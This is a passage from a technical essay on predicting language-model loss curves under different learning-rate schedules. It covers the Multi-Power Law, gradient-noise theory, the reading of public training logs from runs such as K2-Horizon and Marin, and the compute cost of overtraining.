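The annealing law implies that the effect of a drop in the learning rate approaches its limit exponentially. With λ at 0.999, half of the effect occurs within about 700 steps and 99 percent within about 4,600. To check this, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, trained a model at a rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then cut the rate to 0.00009 in a single step. The resulting reduction in loss grew toward 0.09 nats, but it kept growing for longer than an exponential allows, and a power law fitted it better.

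Their formula keeps the first two terms of the annealing law and replaces the third:

L = L0 + A·S1^(−α) − B·Σ (η_{k−1} − η_k)·G_k

The sum runs over all steps k so far. Each drop in the rate, η_{k−1} − η_k, contributes in proportion to its size, and G_k is the share of its effect that has arrived:

G_k = 1 − (1 + c·S_k/η_k^q)^(−p)

S_k is the sum of the learning rates since step k, and B, c, p and q are fitted constants. G_k starts near 0 and approaches 1 as a power law.

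The Multi-Power Law also corrects a flaw in the annealing law, where past drops in the learning rate keep lowering the predicted loss with every step, even if the rate is almost zero and the parameters have practically stopped moving. In the Multi-Power Law, the effect of a drop depends on how much the optimizer has moved since then. Tissue and colleagues had noticed the flaw in their annealing law, but the correction they tried made little difference to the fit.

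Luo and colleagues fitted both formulas to three runs of at most 24,000 steps, then used them to predict the loss curves of other schedules, some with 72,000 steps. The table shows the average absolute error in nats.

| Model size | Annealing law | Multi-Power Law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million parameters | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

The improvement is consistent but modest. Some systematic error remains, since changing the random seed shifts the final loss by only about 0.001 nats. The tests include heavy overtraining, as the longest runs of the smallest model used 36 billion tokens, or about 1,440 per parameter.

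The formula saves developers a lot of compute. Luo and colleagues used one constant-rate run and one cosine run of 24,000 steps to predict the final loss of a 400-million-parameter model after 128,000 steps of cosine training. Their error was less than a third of the error from an ordinary data-scaling law fitted to the final losses of six cosine runs, and their two runs took about a fifth as much compute as those six.

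One of their findings supports the constant-rate substitute. When they varied the length of the first stage, before the rate dropped, it had only a weak influence on the size and speed of the later reduction in loss, so they left it out of the formula. If a drop in the rate reduces loss by the same amount late in training as early on, the decay gain should stay roughly constant once the decay is long enough, and the slope of the constant-rate curve should be nearly right.

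However, Luo and colleagues list this simplification as one likely cause of the small deviations between their predicted and actual curves. The deviations were largest in long runs and at high peak rates. Forecasters are interested in long runs, usually with high peak rates. The finding also concerns runs compared at equal S1. A decaying run needs more tokens to reach the same S1, so the reductions they measured are larger than the decay gain at equal token counts.

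The scheduled learning rate may not be the right input to these formulas. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small language model on a consumer graphics card, fits the Multi-Power Law to an "effective" learning rate for one group of weights. If the effective rate rises or falls while the scheduled rate is constant, the slope of the loss curve in the constant phase reflects that change as well as the added data.

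### Decay terms that depend on model size

Tissue and colleagues also extended their formula to several model sizes:

L = L0 + A·S1^(−α) + B·N^(−β) − C·N^g·S2

The exponent g is positive, so the same learning-rate decay lowers a larger model's loss more. The factor was added after comparisons of constant-rate and decayed losses at several model sizes and training lengths showed that the gain from decay rose with both. The extended formula then predicted the loss curve of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, larger than any used in the fit.

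A similar term appears in a law for models that process both images and text. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, mostly at a constant rate, to find out when developers should add images to the training data. An extension of their law covers decay by subtracting

H·N^(−ζ)·g(R)·S2

from the constant-rate loss. H is a fitted constant, and g(R) adjusts for the share R of image-related tokens in the data. For loss on ordinary text, ζ is negative, so the gain from decay grows with model size. For loss on image captions, ζ is about zero and the gain is the same at every size. A correction for decay that works for one kind of data may therefore be wrong for another.

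The text result agrees with Tissue and colleagues and with the OpenEuroLLM runs, but it shares a weakness with those runs, because Liew and colleagues used the same peak learning rate, 0.0004, for every model size. The size effect could shrink or disappear if each model had a suitable rate.

If the effect is real, the extended annealing law explains how measuring loss at a constant learning rate could miss part of the coupling between model size and data. Only the law's decay term combines model size with training length, and at a constant rate S2 is zero, so the loss is purely additive. When the decay is a fixed fraction of the run, S2 grows with the number of tokens, so larger models gain more from additional data after decay than before it. The coupling that Videau and colleagues measured has the same direction.

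The annealing area levels off in long decays, so this mechanism would mainly affect shorter runs and probably explains only part of the coupling. Comparing the slopes of two model sizes before and after decay would show how much it contributes.

### Why lowering the rate lowers the loss

The usual explanation is the gradient noise that keeps the parameters fluctuating at a high rate, and a model with a single parameter θ shows how much loss it adds. Let its loss be ½hθ², which is lowest at zero. The curvature h says how steeply the loss rises on either side. At each step, the optimizer moves the parameter by

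−η·(hθ + noise)

where the noise has variance σ². Let V be the average of θ² after many steps. One more step shrinks θ by the factor (1 − ηh) and adds fresh noise, so V must satisfy

V = (1 − ηh)²·V + η²σ²

For small learning rates, this gives V ≈ ησ²/(2h), so the average excess loss is ½hV ≈ ησ²/4. The excess is proportional to the learning rate and doesn't depend on the curvature h. Lowering the rate to zero slowly enough removes the excess.

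The parameter takes on the order of 1/(ηh) steps to settle after a change in the learning rate. In a model with many parameters, steep directions settle faster than flat ones, and the sum of many exponential approaches at widely varying speeds can look like a power law. Luo and colleagues proved that a formula close to theirs holds in such a quadratic model if the curvatures and the noise follow power laws. In their theorem, the floor L0 of a constant-rate run consists entirely of noise, and a long enough decay of the learning rate to zero removes all of it.

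This account favors the constant-rate substitute, because removing a fixed amount of noise changes only the floor. But in real training, the speed at which a drop in the learning rate takes effect depends on the new rate, which the fitted formula captures and the theorem's quadratic model does not. Luo and colleagues suspect that changing the rate also changes the curvature of the loss around the current parameters, which a quadratic model can't represent. If so, the noise level could also drift over a long run.

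Wen and colleagues, a separate group, proposed a more visual version in 2025. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the loss of a language model is like a deep valley with a river at the bottom. Training moves the parameters slowly downstream while noise throws them between the steep sides. A high learning rate carries them further along the river, and the final decay lets them drop to the bottom. This explains why WSD works well, but it is a conjecture about the shape of the loss.

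In this picture, the constant-rate curve has the right slope if the parameters stay at the same average height above the river throughout the run. In the one-parameter model, that height depends on the rate and the noise but not on how steep the sides are. There would therefore be no error if the valley only became narrower, but the gain would grow if gradient noise increased.

Schaipp and colleagues, also in 2025, compared learning-rate schedules with the theory of convex optimization, which studies bowl-shaped functions, and used simulations to choose peak rates and schedules for continued training. A standard result in that theory has the same two parts as the noise model. After T steps at a constant rate η, the average gap to the lowest possible loss is at most

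R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

R is the initial distance from the best parameters, and G is an upper bound on the size of the gradients. The first part shrinks with training, and the second is a floor proportional to the learning rate. Language-model training isn't convex, so the theory offers an analogy for the effect of decay but doesn't guarantee it.

### Can the schedule change the exponent?

In the annealing law and the Multi-Power Law, learning-rate decay subtracts a term from a power law whose exponent stays the same. However, *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the loss under any schedule for a simplified learning problem and finds that the tuned loss falls faster with data under WSD than at a constant rate. If language models behave the same way, a constant-rate curve needs its exponent corrected as well as its level.

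In kernel regression, the model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights. Two numbers describe the problem. The first, called b here, says how quickly the features decline in importance. The second, s, says how easy the task is for the model, and a higher s means faster learning. Let r be the learning rate divided by the batch size, D the number of training examples, M the model size and σ² the noise in the training labels. At a constant rate, the loss above its irreducible part is, apart from constant factors,

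M^(−sb) + (rD)^(−s) + r·σ²

The three terms come from limited model size, limited training and gradient noise.

Suppose a researcher tunes the constant rate r for each amount of data D. A higher rate speeds up learning but adds noise, and the best rate falls as D^(−s/(s+1)). The loss then falls with the same exponent. WSD keeps the rate high for most of the run and removes the noise at the end, so the loss falls as D^(−s) on hard tasks (those with s below 1 − 1/b). If s is 0.5, the exponents are 0.33 for the tuned constant rate and 0.50 for WSD, so a hundredfold increase in data would leave 22 percent of the data-dependent loss with the constant rate and 10 percent with WSD.

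In this comparison, the researcher retunes the rate for every amount of data, whereas a forecaster usually has one run with a fixed rate. When r is fixed, the noise term is a constant floor and the rest of the curve falls as D^(−s), with the same exponent as WSD on a hard task. The table compares four procedures on two example tasks with a very large model, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponents in the first and third rows follow from setting a fixed rate in the published theorems.

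| Procedure | Hard task (s = 0.5, b = 4) | Easy task (s = 1, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| one run at a fixed constant rate, measured above its noise floor | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| constant rate, tuned again for each amount of data | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| decay branches from one run with a fixed peak rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| WSD, peak rate tuned again for each amount of data | 0.50 | 0.67 |

On the hard task, the single constant-rate curve gives the right exponent, but taking the lowest constant-rate loss at each token count gives the wrong one. On the easy task, the single curve overestimates the exponent. The model learns the signal so quickly that the noise left after decay limits its final loss, and that noise shrinks more slowly.

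Gradient noise also takes time to build up in this theory, because flat directions respond slowly. With b = 2 and a constant rate, the noise reaches 90 percent of its final level when the summed learning rate is about 100 in the theory's units, and 99 percent at about 10,000. The decay gain would therefore grow during training and gradually level off, much as in the annealing-law example. On an easy task, the slow build-up would also distort a power law fitted to the constant-rate curve.

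It is hard to tell whether language models resemble the easy-task or the hard-task column. The theory predicts that as data increases, the best peak rate for WSD stays the same on hard tasks and falls on easy ones. Poolside's best rate fell as D^(−0.27), which suggests the easy case. But the theory covers plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, and Poolside's result could also reflect a different optimizer.

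Other assumptions also limit how far the result carries over to language models. The features are fixed, whereas a language model learns its own, which is probably a large part of how it improves. The loss is quadratic, and the importance of the features and the difficulty of the task follow exact power laws. But the assumption that each example appears only once fits most language-model training well, and constant label noise is a reasonable stand-in for the unpredictability of text.

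Li and colleagues also tested the formula on language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters. They fitted it to a run in which the learning rate dropped twice near the end, and it closely predicted the loss curves for cosine and WSD schedules. All of these runs used 20 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the formula describes how loss responds to a schedule, but a test at one training length can't show that the schedule changes the data exponent.

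### Data or optimization steps

A published loss curve usually plots loss against tokens, but the formulas above are written in terms of the optimizer's progress. If a developer doubles the batch size and leaves the learning rate unchanged, the same tokens provide half as many steps, so S1 in the annealing law is half as large. In the kernel-regression theory, r is half as large, so the model learns less from the same data but also has half the noise. The curve therefore depends both on what can be learned from the text and on how efficiently the optimizer uses each token at the chosen settings.

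*Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two exponents that are easy to confuse. One describes how fast the loss falls with steps during a single run, and the other how fast the best achievable loss falls with data when the researcher tunes the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data.

They studied a single layer that sorts random inputs into 128 classes and learns from the labels of a fixed "teacher" layer. With SGD, both exponents were close to one third. With Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, no single exponent described a run because the loss had two parts. One part came from predictions that were not yet confident enough and fell with an exponent of 0.48. The other came from noise that turned the weights in slightly wrong directions, and it fell with an exponent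 of only 0.08. Yet the tuned loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 for both optimizers.

The exponent measured from a single run can mislead. In the theory, the slow part makes up about a third of the loss when the learning rate is optimal. From there, training for ten times as many steps at the same settings reduces the loss to 50 percent of its starting value, and another tenfold increase reduces it to 30 percent. If the settings were retuned for each run length, the loss would fall to 46 and then 22 percent. The single run's apparent exponent drops from 0.30 over the first tenfold increase to 0.21 over the second, even though the value of data follows the same power law throughout.

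At the token count for which a run's learning rate is optimal, however, the run's loss curve touches the tuned curve and has the same slope, because a small change in the rate has almost no effect on the loss there. With Adam, the best rate falls as data increases. A developer who plans to decay the rate chooses a high one, which is optimal at a constant rate only for a short run. The curves therefore touch early, and the constant-rate slope is too shallow for the rest of the run.

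Lee and colleagues found about the same tuned exponent, within 2.5 percent of one third, for six of the seven other optimizers they tried. This seems to conflict with Everett and Qiu's finding that ADANA's advantage over AdamW grows with the amount of data. But ADANA was not among the seven, and Everett and Qiu trained real language models, so their result is more relevant to practice.

The schedule experiments bear directly on the kernel-regression result. Lee and colleagues trained with cosine decay and WSD, tuning the peak rate for each amount of data up to 2.5 times the best constant rate. Both schedules lowered the loss by 30 to 60 percent but left the exponent within 0.03 of one third. The exponent became steeper only when the rate decayed to zero and the peak could rise without limit relative to the best constant rate.

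The two theories disagree less than they seem to. In the kernel-regression theory, WSD has a better exponent on hard tasks because its peak rate stays high while the best constant rate falls with more data. The ratio of the peak rate to the best constant rate grows as D^(s/(s+1)), or 4.6-fold for a hundredfold increase in data when s is 0.5. If this ratio were capped, the peak rate would have to fall as fast as the best constant rate, and the learning term would shrink with the exponent s/(s+1), just as at a constant rate.

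The key question for language models is therefore whether the ratio of the best peak learning rate for a decayed run to the best constant rate grows with training length. In very large networks, training becomes unstable at high rates, which limits how far this ratio can grow. The OpenEuroLLM search didn't include low enough rates to measure the ratio, but a wider search at several training lengths would show whether it grows.

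The exponent of one third is less certain than the distinction between the two exponents. It lies between the two Chinchilla estimates of the data exponent, but other runs and equations have given values well outside that range. The toy problem has one layer, no weight decay and no randomness in its labels, and its power law depends on the weights being able to grow without limit. With less certain labels, such as the next word in real text, the power law would hold only over a limited range.

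Changing the batch size tests whether a fitted loss curve depends on the number of tokens or the number of steps. Luo and colleagues trained 25-million-parameter models with batches of 64, 128 and 256 sequences. The Multi-Power Law fitted all three well, but its constants changed with the batch size. A forecaster who applies one developer's curve to a run with larger batches therefore has to fit the constants again, because matching the two runs by tokens or by steps isn't enough.

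## Reading the constant-rate phase of large training runs

Fitting one curve to a run assumes that the data and settings stayed the same throughout. Developers of large models often change the data, the batches and sometimes the architecture mid-run, because they want the best model they can finish by a deadline.

### Schedules of six large runs

The table covers six runs from five developers. The schedule of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the family of six open models of the same name from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese models. Marin, an open-source project, has published retrospectives on its 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter runs that discuss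 the mistakes made. The last row is Laguna XS.2 from Poolside.

| Run | Parameters (active per token) | Pre-training tokens | Peak rate | Constant phase | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B (37B) | 14.8T | 0.00022 | to 10T | no training log |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 375B (23B) | 15.1T | 0.00014 | whole run, with a restart at 7.05T | training log |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32B | 21.9T | 0.00015 | whole run | training log |
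| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6B | 10.5T | 0.0003 | two stretches, ending near 6.1T and 10.1T | report plots benchmark scores, not loss |
| Marin 8B | 8B | 12.75T | 0.0017 | longest stretch from 4.78T to 11.1T | training log |
| Laguna XS.2 | 33.4B (3B) | over 30T | 0.0005 | first 70 percent of steps | no training log |

The precision of a γ estimate depends mostly on the ratio between the last and first token counts of the stretch used to fit it. Marin's longest stretch covers more than 6 trillion tokens, but the cumulative token count grows only by a factor of 2.3. DeepSeek raised the batch size over the first 469 billion tokens and then kept it fixed, so the token count grows 21-fold over the part of its constant-rate phase where the batch size is also constant.

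The K2-Horizon 32B run is better still. After a warmup of 60 billion tokens, its learning rate, batch size and text mixture stayed the same to the end. A fit starting at 200 billion tokens would cover a 110-fold increase in training tokens. The 3.7B, 7B and 36B models in the family had the same token budget and batch size. All four models are heavily overtrained, with about 5,800 tokens per non-embedding parameter for the 3.7B model and 680 for the 32B model.

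### A worked reading

The K2 report gives loss values only for the 375B model, so the example starts with that model. The team trained it in two phases. At the start of the second phase, they changed the text mixture, discarded the optimizer state and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps.

The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. It then fell to 1.01 by step 50,000 and 0.98 over the final 1,000 steps, which was still higher than at the end of the first phase, even after more than twice as much training. The K2 team warns that the loss levels aren't comparable because the two phases use different text, so a fit has to use only one phase and leave out the new warmup.

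The next step is to smooth the losses. The K2 team plots a running median over 201 steps. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead uses an exponential moving average that gives each new loss a weight of 1 percent. A median is less sensitive to spikes. If the loss jumps from 0.9 to 2 for four steps, a 201-step mean rises by 0.02 nats, while the median hardly changes.

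Two printed values of the second phase remain, at 50,000 and 240,000 steps. They can't determine all three constants, but γ follows once the forecaster assumes a floor:

γ = ln[(1.01 − L0)/(0.98 − L0)] / ln(D2/D1)

D1 and D2 are the token counts at the two points. The forecaster also has to choose where to start counting. D goes from 8.7 to 15.1 trillion if the count includes the first phase, and from 1.7 to 8.1 trillion if it covers only the second.

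| Assumed floor | γ, counting all tokens | γ, counting second-phase tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The two printed losses are consistent with almost any exponent. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since the true fall could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04 nats. With a floor of 0.80 and all tokens counted, that range alone allows γ to be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.38.

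The full training log would remove the rounding problem and supply a third point. The rest of the example uses **synthetic data** to show how much uncertainty would remain. The invented run follows the 8-billion-parameter model from the discussion of decay gains, with a constant 0.05 nats added to the floor:

L = 2.040 + 0.085·D^(−0.366), with D in trillions of tokens

Take smoothed losses L1, L2 and L3 at three token counts, each r times the one before. The fitted constants are then

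r^γ = (L1 − L2)/(L2 − L3)

L0 = L3 − (L2 − L3)/(r^γ − 1)

At 1, 4 and 16 trillion tokens, the losses are 2.1250, 2.0912 and 2.0708. Each drop spans a fourfold increase in tokens, and the first is 1.66 times the second, so 4^γ = 1.66. This gives γ = 0.37 and L0 = 2.040, as expected.

Now suppose the middle loss is off by 0.002 nats because the text at that point was slightly easier or harder than average. The table shows γ for three starting points.

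| Token counts used (trillions) | Middle loss 0.002 too low | Exact | Middle loss 0.002 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 2, 16 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 1, 4, 16 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 4, 8, 16 | 0.97 | 0.37 | no fit |

In the last row, when the middle loss is too high, the second fall is larger than the first, which a power law with a floor cannot produce. Starting earlier makes the fit much more stable. However, if the loss at 0.25 trillion tokens were 0.01 nats above the power law, the first row would give 0.43 even with an exact middle loss.

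The assumed floor has a larger effect on γ. The next table uses the exact losses at 1 and 16 trillion tokens. The first floor, 1.82, is the refitted Chinchilla value of E, which leaves out the size penalty.

| Assumed floor | γ | Predicted fall from 16T to 32T | Predicted fall with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.251 |
| 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.009 | 0.071 |
| 2.04 (true) | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.031 |
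| 2.05 | 0.46 | 0.006 | 0.021 |

The highest γ is more than six times the lowest, but the forecasts for the next doubling differ only by a factor of about two.

### Changes during the run

Changing the training text mixture can change the loss by far more than the effect the forecaster is looking for. In the K2-Horizon 375B run, it raised the loss by about 0.1 nats, while doubling the data in the synthetic example lowers the loss by less than 0.01. A held-out test set doesn't fully solve the problem. When Marin switched its 8B model to a new web collection, the model's loss on a fixed sample of web text settled considerably lower. The team suspects this was because the new training text was formatted more like the test sample.

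The definition of the loss may also change during a run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes models trained on text, images and audio. Their loss covers all three kinds of token in the first stage, but only text tokens later. The learning rate stays at its peak across that boundary, so a stretch of the loss curve chosen by learning rate alone would combine two different losses.

*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) surveys recent open models and finds that most change the batch size during training, usually in steps. With optimizers such as AdamW, the noise depends roughly on the learning rate divided by the square root of the batch size. When Marin tripled the batch size at about 2.8 trillion tokens, it raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0017, a factor of roughly the square root of three, which should have kept the noise about the same.

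Liu and colleagues quadrupled the batch size in the second phase of their 8B run and kept the peak learning rate at 0.0003. By the same rule, this would halve the noise. If noise had been adding 0.05 nats to the loss, the loss would fall by 0.025 nats without any benefit from new data. But the larger batches also meant fewer updates per token, and the team changed the training text at the same time, so the loss curve alone isn't enough to separate these effects.

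The number of tokens processed can also exceed the number of distinct tokens, and a fit based on tokens processed counts repeated text as new data. Liu and colleagues sampled books, encyclopedias and other curated text more often than web pages. By the end of the first phase, the model had seen most of the Japanese web text about once and the curated text about twice.

Repeating a very large dataset a few times probably does little harm. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), the number of useful passes grew with the logarithm of the dataset's size, for datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. But *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a test of heavy repetition, with 75 million tokens of text and a model of about 150 million parameters. The validation loss reached its minimum after 16 passes and then rose steadily,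 which a falling power law can't describe. Training loss can hide this rise because it includes text the model has already learned.

The order of the text can also affect the training loss. During the first attempt at the final decay of its 32B model, Marin saw the training loss jump to a new level and stay there, while the validation loss didn't change. The mixture was the same, but a weak shuffling method had put related documents close together. Better shuffling removed the jump. An outsider who saw only the training loss might have concluded that the model had suddenly changed.

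Loss spikes are easier to handle if they are brief, and half of those in the 375B model's first phase lasted four steps or fewer. However, spikes can continue past the early part of a run. In the K2-Horizon runs with a constant learning rate, 43 to 67 percent of the spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, compared with 91 percent in the 0.9B run, which used cosine decay. The K2 team suspects that the long stretch at a high learning rate explains the difference.

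Public logs may also contain training that never contributed to the final model. When the loss becomes unstable, developers return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the steps. In the first phase of the 375B run, 184 of the 267 spikes were on branches the team later discarded. Similarly, Marin's *Tootsie 8B rewarm v1 ("adept-phoenix")* notes that its final segment starts from a slightly earlier checkpoint of another run. An outsider has to work out which segments led to the released model before fitting anything.

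Some repairs change the model as well. Marin's 32B run became so unstable after 80,000 steps that the team added normalization to the attention layers and continued from the existing weights. The loss jumped and took about 10 billion tokens to recover. A fit should start after the recovery, and it will describe only the modified architecture.

### Warmup and the early part of the curve

Warmup can still affect the loss curve after the warmup steps are left out. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained small language models with a warmup and then a constant learning rate. At high peak rates, a longer warmup could give a higher loss than a shorter one at first but a lower loss later, after both warmups had ended. The constant-rate curves therefore had different shapes even though their learning rates were by then identical.

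Their explanation relies on directions in which the loss is nearly too steep for the peak rate. As in the one-parameter model of gradient noise, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 1.9, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves 90 percent of the error on the other side. Smaller steps during warmup remove that error much faster but slow progress in flatter directions. A long warmup therefore slows early progress but leads to a lower loss later.

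The law that they fitted has two terms that shrink with training:

L = L∞ + A·τ^(−p) + K·τ^(−q)·(W + w0)^(−s)

W is the number of warmup steps, and w0 is a small constant that keeps the equation usable when W is zero. τ is the total number of steps minus half the warmup steps, because the learning rate averages half its peak during warmup. The first term reflects slower early progress, and the second is the error that warmup can reduce. A single power law fitted to this curve has an exponent between p and q, which can change with the relative sizes of the two terms.

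The effect is probably smaller in most large runs. In the best small runs, warmup took 23 to 39 percent of 128,000 steps. The K2-Horizon 32B run spent only 3,000 of its 1.1 million steps on warmup, so the direct effect on τ is negligible by 200 billion tokens. The optimal warmup also grew with training length mainly at high peak learning rates. But nobody has tested the law at close to this scale, so it is still worth checking whether γ changes with the starting point.

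### The drop at the end

Many published loss curves fall steeply once the learning rate starts to decay. Developers often introduce their best text at the same time, so the drop may not reflect the gain from decay alone.

After pre-training the 375B model, the K2 team averaged its last few checkpoints, lengthened its context window and switched to more carefully selected text. The loss fell from 0.98 at the end of pre-training to 0.81 over the first 100 steps of the next stage, then to 0.65 as the learning rate decayed to 10 percent of its peak. The total fall of 0.33 nats is several times the gains from decay in the controlled examples. Much of it probably comes from easier text and longer context, since the loss dropped by 0.17 before the new decay began.

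*MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small European model, attributes the sharp drop in the final training phase to high-quality data, which made up 30 percent of the new mixture. That explanation is incomplete, because the learning rate was also falling to zero. The curve can't show how much each change contributed.

The test text can even make the combined effect look harmful. During the first decay of Marin's 8B model, the loss on one held-out web sample rose considerably. The team had changed the training mixture and suspected that a mismatch in formatting caused the rise. It saw no rise in a later decay with a different web collection. In another experiment with a very low final rate, the *training* loss slowly increased because the weights of the output layer were growing out of control. Adding a small penalty on the outputs fixed the problem.

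To measure the decay gain, a developer needs a branch that decays the learning rate without changing the training text. Liu and colleagues made three such branches in the first phase of their 8B run, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Benchmark scores rose quickly in each one. Every decay lasted 100,000 steps, or 210 billion tokens, which was 10 percent of the shortest branch's total tokens but only 3.3 percent of the longest's. Longer decays gave better results in the team's preliminary tests, so the final losses of these branches could understate the benefit of more data.

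### Training again on a different mixture

When a run has two phases, starting the fit at the boundary avoids mixing two kinds of text. But the second phase starts from a trained model, and Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that this affects the exponent. They ran more than 450 experiments in which they trained a model on web text and then either continued on code or mathematics or enlarged the model and trained it further. Their law for the final loss is

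L = E + A·D1^(−α1)·D2^(−α2 + α3·log D1)

D1 and D2 are the token counts of the two stages. The exponent on D2 is α2 − α3·log D1, so it falls by a fixed amount each time D1 doubles. A longer first stage lowers the second stage's starting loss but makes each proportional increase in D2 less useful.

For a 100-million-parameter model that moved from web text to code, this law had an average error of 0.0016 when each point was predicted from the others. The error was 0.0021 without the interaction between D1 and D2, and 0.0039 with an additive form. The interaction also improved the fit when the second stage started from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet decayed, which is the case closest to a change of text during a constant-rate phase.

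Liew and Kato suggest that heavily trained parameters adapt less easily to new conditions. Part of the decline could also be a matter of counting. Suppose that both stages used identical text, so that the loss above its floor depended only on the total, as (D1 + D2)^(−γ). On a logarithmic plot against D2 alone, the local exponent would be

γ·D2/(D1 + D2)

The exponent falls as D1 grows, even though the text is as useful as before. In the K2-Horizon 375B run, where D1 is about 7 trillion tokens, the exponent would be only 19 percent of γ after 1.7 trillion second-phase tokens and 53 percent after 8 trillion. This is why the two ways of counting gave such different results in the worked reading.

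When the text changes in practice, the right count probably lies between the two, because earlier training helps with the new material, but less than the same number of new tokens would. Liew and Kato's law also can't hold for every training length, because the exponent would eventually become negative, and they acknowledge that their equation has limits at very large token counts. An exponent from a second phase therefore applies only to that training history and shouldn't be used for a model trained from scratch.

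### What an outsider can still learn

Public runs offer some evidence on whether the decay gain changes during training. While training its 8B model, Marin kept a running average of the weights over roughly the last 200 steps, which removes some of the noise without lowering the learning rate. The averaged model's loss on web text was lower than the unaveraged model's by about 0.015 bits per byte in one phase and 0.017 in a later phase that lasted more than 6 trillion tokens. The team was surprised that the gap did not trend up or down within either phase.

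If a token averages 4.5 bytes, those gaps are about 0.047 and 0.053 nats per token. This is the best sign from a large run that the gain may be nearly constant, but the evidence is limited. Averaging over 200 steps removes only the faster fluctuations, so slower ones could build up unnoticed. The 0.006-nat difference between the phases is also about as large as the error that would matter in the 8-billion-parameter example, although the text changed between the phases.

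Outsiders could extend this test without training anything, because the K2 team has released nearly 70 checkpoints for most of its models. They could average neighboring checkpoints at several points in a run and measure the loss on fixed text to see whether the benefit of averaging grows. Checkpoints too far apart would give a poor estimate, because the model would have improved between them.

Comparing slopes between model sizes in the same release also tests the additive law. The 7B and 32B models processed the same batches at every step, as did the 3.7B and 36B models. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's within each pair cancels much of the variation due to easy and hard text. A gap that widens during training would support the coupled law.

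The K2 team plotted the four curves together, each divided by its final loss, and found that they nearly coincide. This is a weak test of coupling at this scale, because the refitted Chinchilla equation predicts that loss falls by only about 0.04 nats between 2.2 and 22 trillion tokens. Even a twofold difference in that fall between models would be hard to see among unsmoothed losses. It could be detectable in the paired logs, but the models' learning rates also differed, which could affect their slopes.

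The most dependable result from a single run is the local slope over a stretch with the same text, batch size and definition of loss. This slope supports a forecast of the loss after the same model's data doubles once more at the same settings. Repeating the fit with different starting points and loss floors gives a range for that forecast, which is more informative than a single value of γ.

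## Forecasts made from loss curves and how they fared

Forecasters use estimates of how much extra data helps to predict the loss of a longer run, to work out how much compute a developer gives up by overtraining, and to compare models trained at very different ratios of tokens to parameters. Under the additive law, the last two questions have simple answers, but those answers are sensitive to the exponents.

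### The compute cost of overtraining

If α and β both equal a, the size penalty and the data penalty are equal at the compute-optimal split, so each is half of the reducible loss R.

Now multiply the ratio D/N by x without changing the training compute. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens rises by a factor of √x and the number of parameters falls by the same factor. The size penalty grows by x^(a/2), the data penalty shrinks by x^(a/2), and the reducible loss becomes

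R · [x^(a/2) + x^(−a/2)] / 2 = R · cosh((a/2)·ln x)

To express this as lost compute, compare the overtrained model with a smaller compute-optimal run that reaches the same loss. Along the optimal path, N and D both grow as √C, so R falls as C^(−a/2). The overtrained run has therefore used more compute than the optimal one by a factor of

penalty = [cosh((a/2)·ln x)]^(2/a)

With a = 0.35, close to both exponents in the refitted Chinchilla law, a model trained at 10 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters has 8 percent more reducible loss than a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute. It uses 1.6 times as much compute as a compute-optimal model with the same loss. At 30 times the optimal ratio, the reducible loss is 18 percent higher and the model uses 2.6 times as much compute.

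A rule of thumb from online discussions of AI forecasting is that the penalty is x^(1/3), which is about 2 when the ratio is 10 times the optimum and about 3 when it is 30 times. The next table compares this rule with the formula for three values of a.

| Ratio relative to the optimum (x) | a = 0.25 | a = 0.35 | a = 0.45 | Rule of thumb, x^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
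| 30 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

The rule is a decent approximation in the range where most overtrained models fall, but no single power of x can describe the penalty, because its slope on logarithmic axes is tanh((a/2)·ln x), which starts at zero and approaches 1. With a = 0.35, the rule overstates the penalty up to a factor of about 60 and understates it beyond that. The relative difference is greatest for small departures from the optimum. Doubling the ratio raises the compute needed by 4 percent according to the formula and 26 percent according to the rule.

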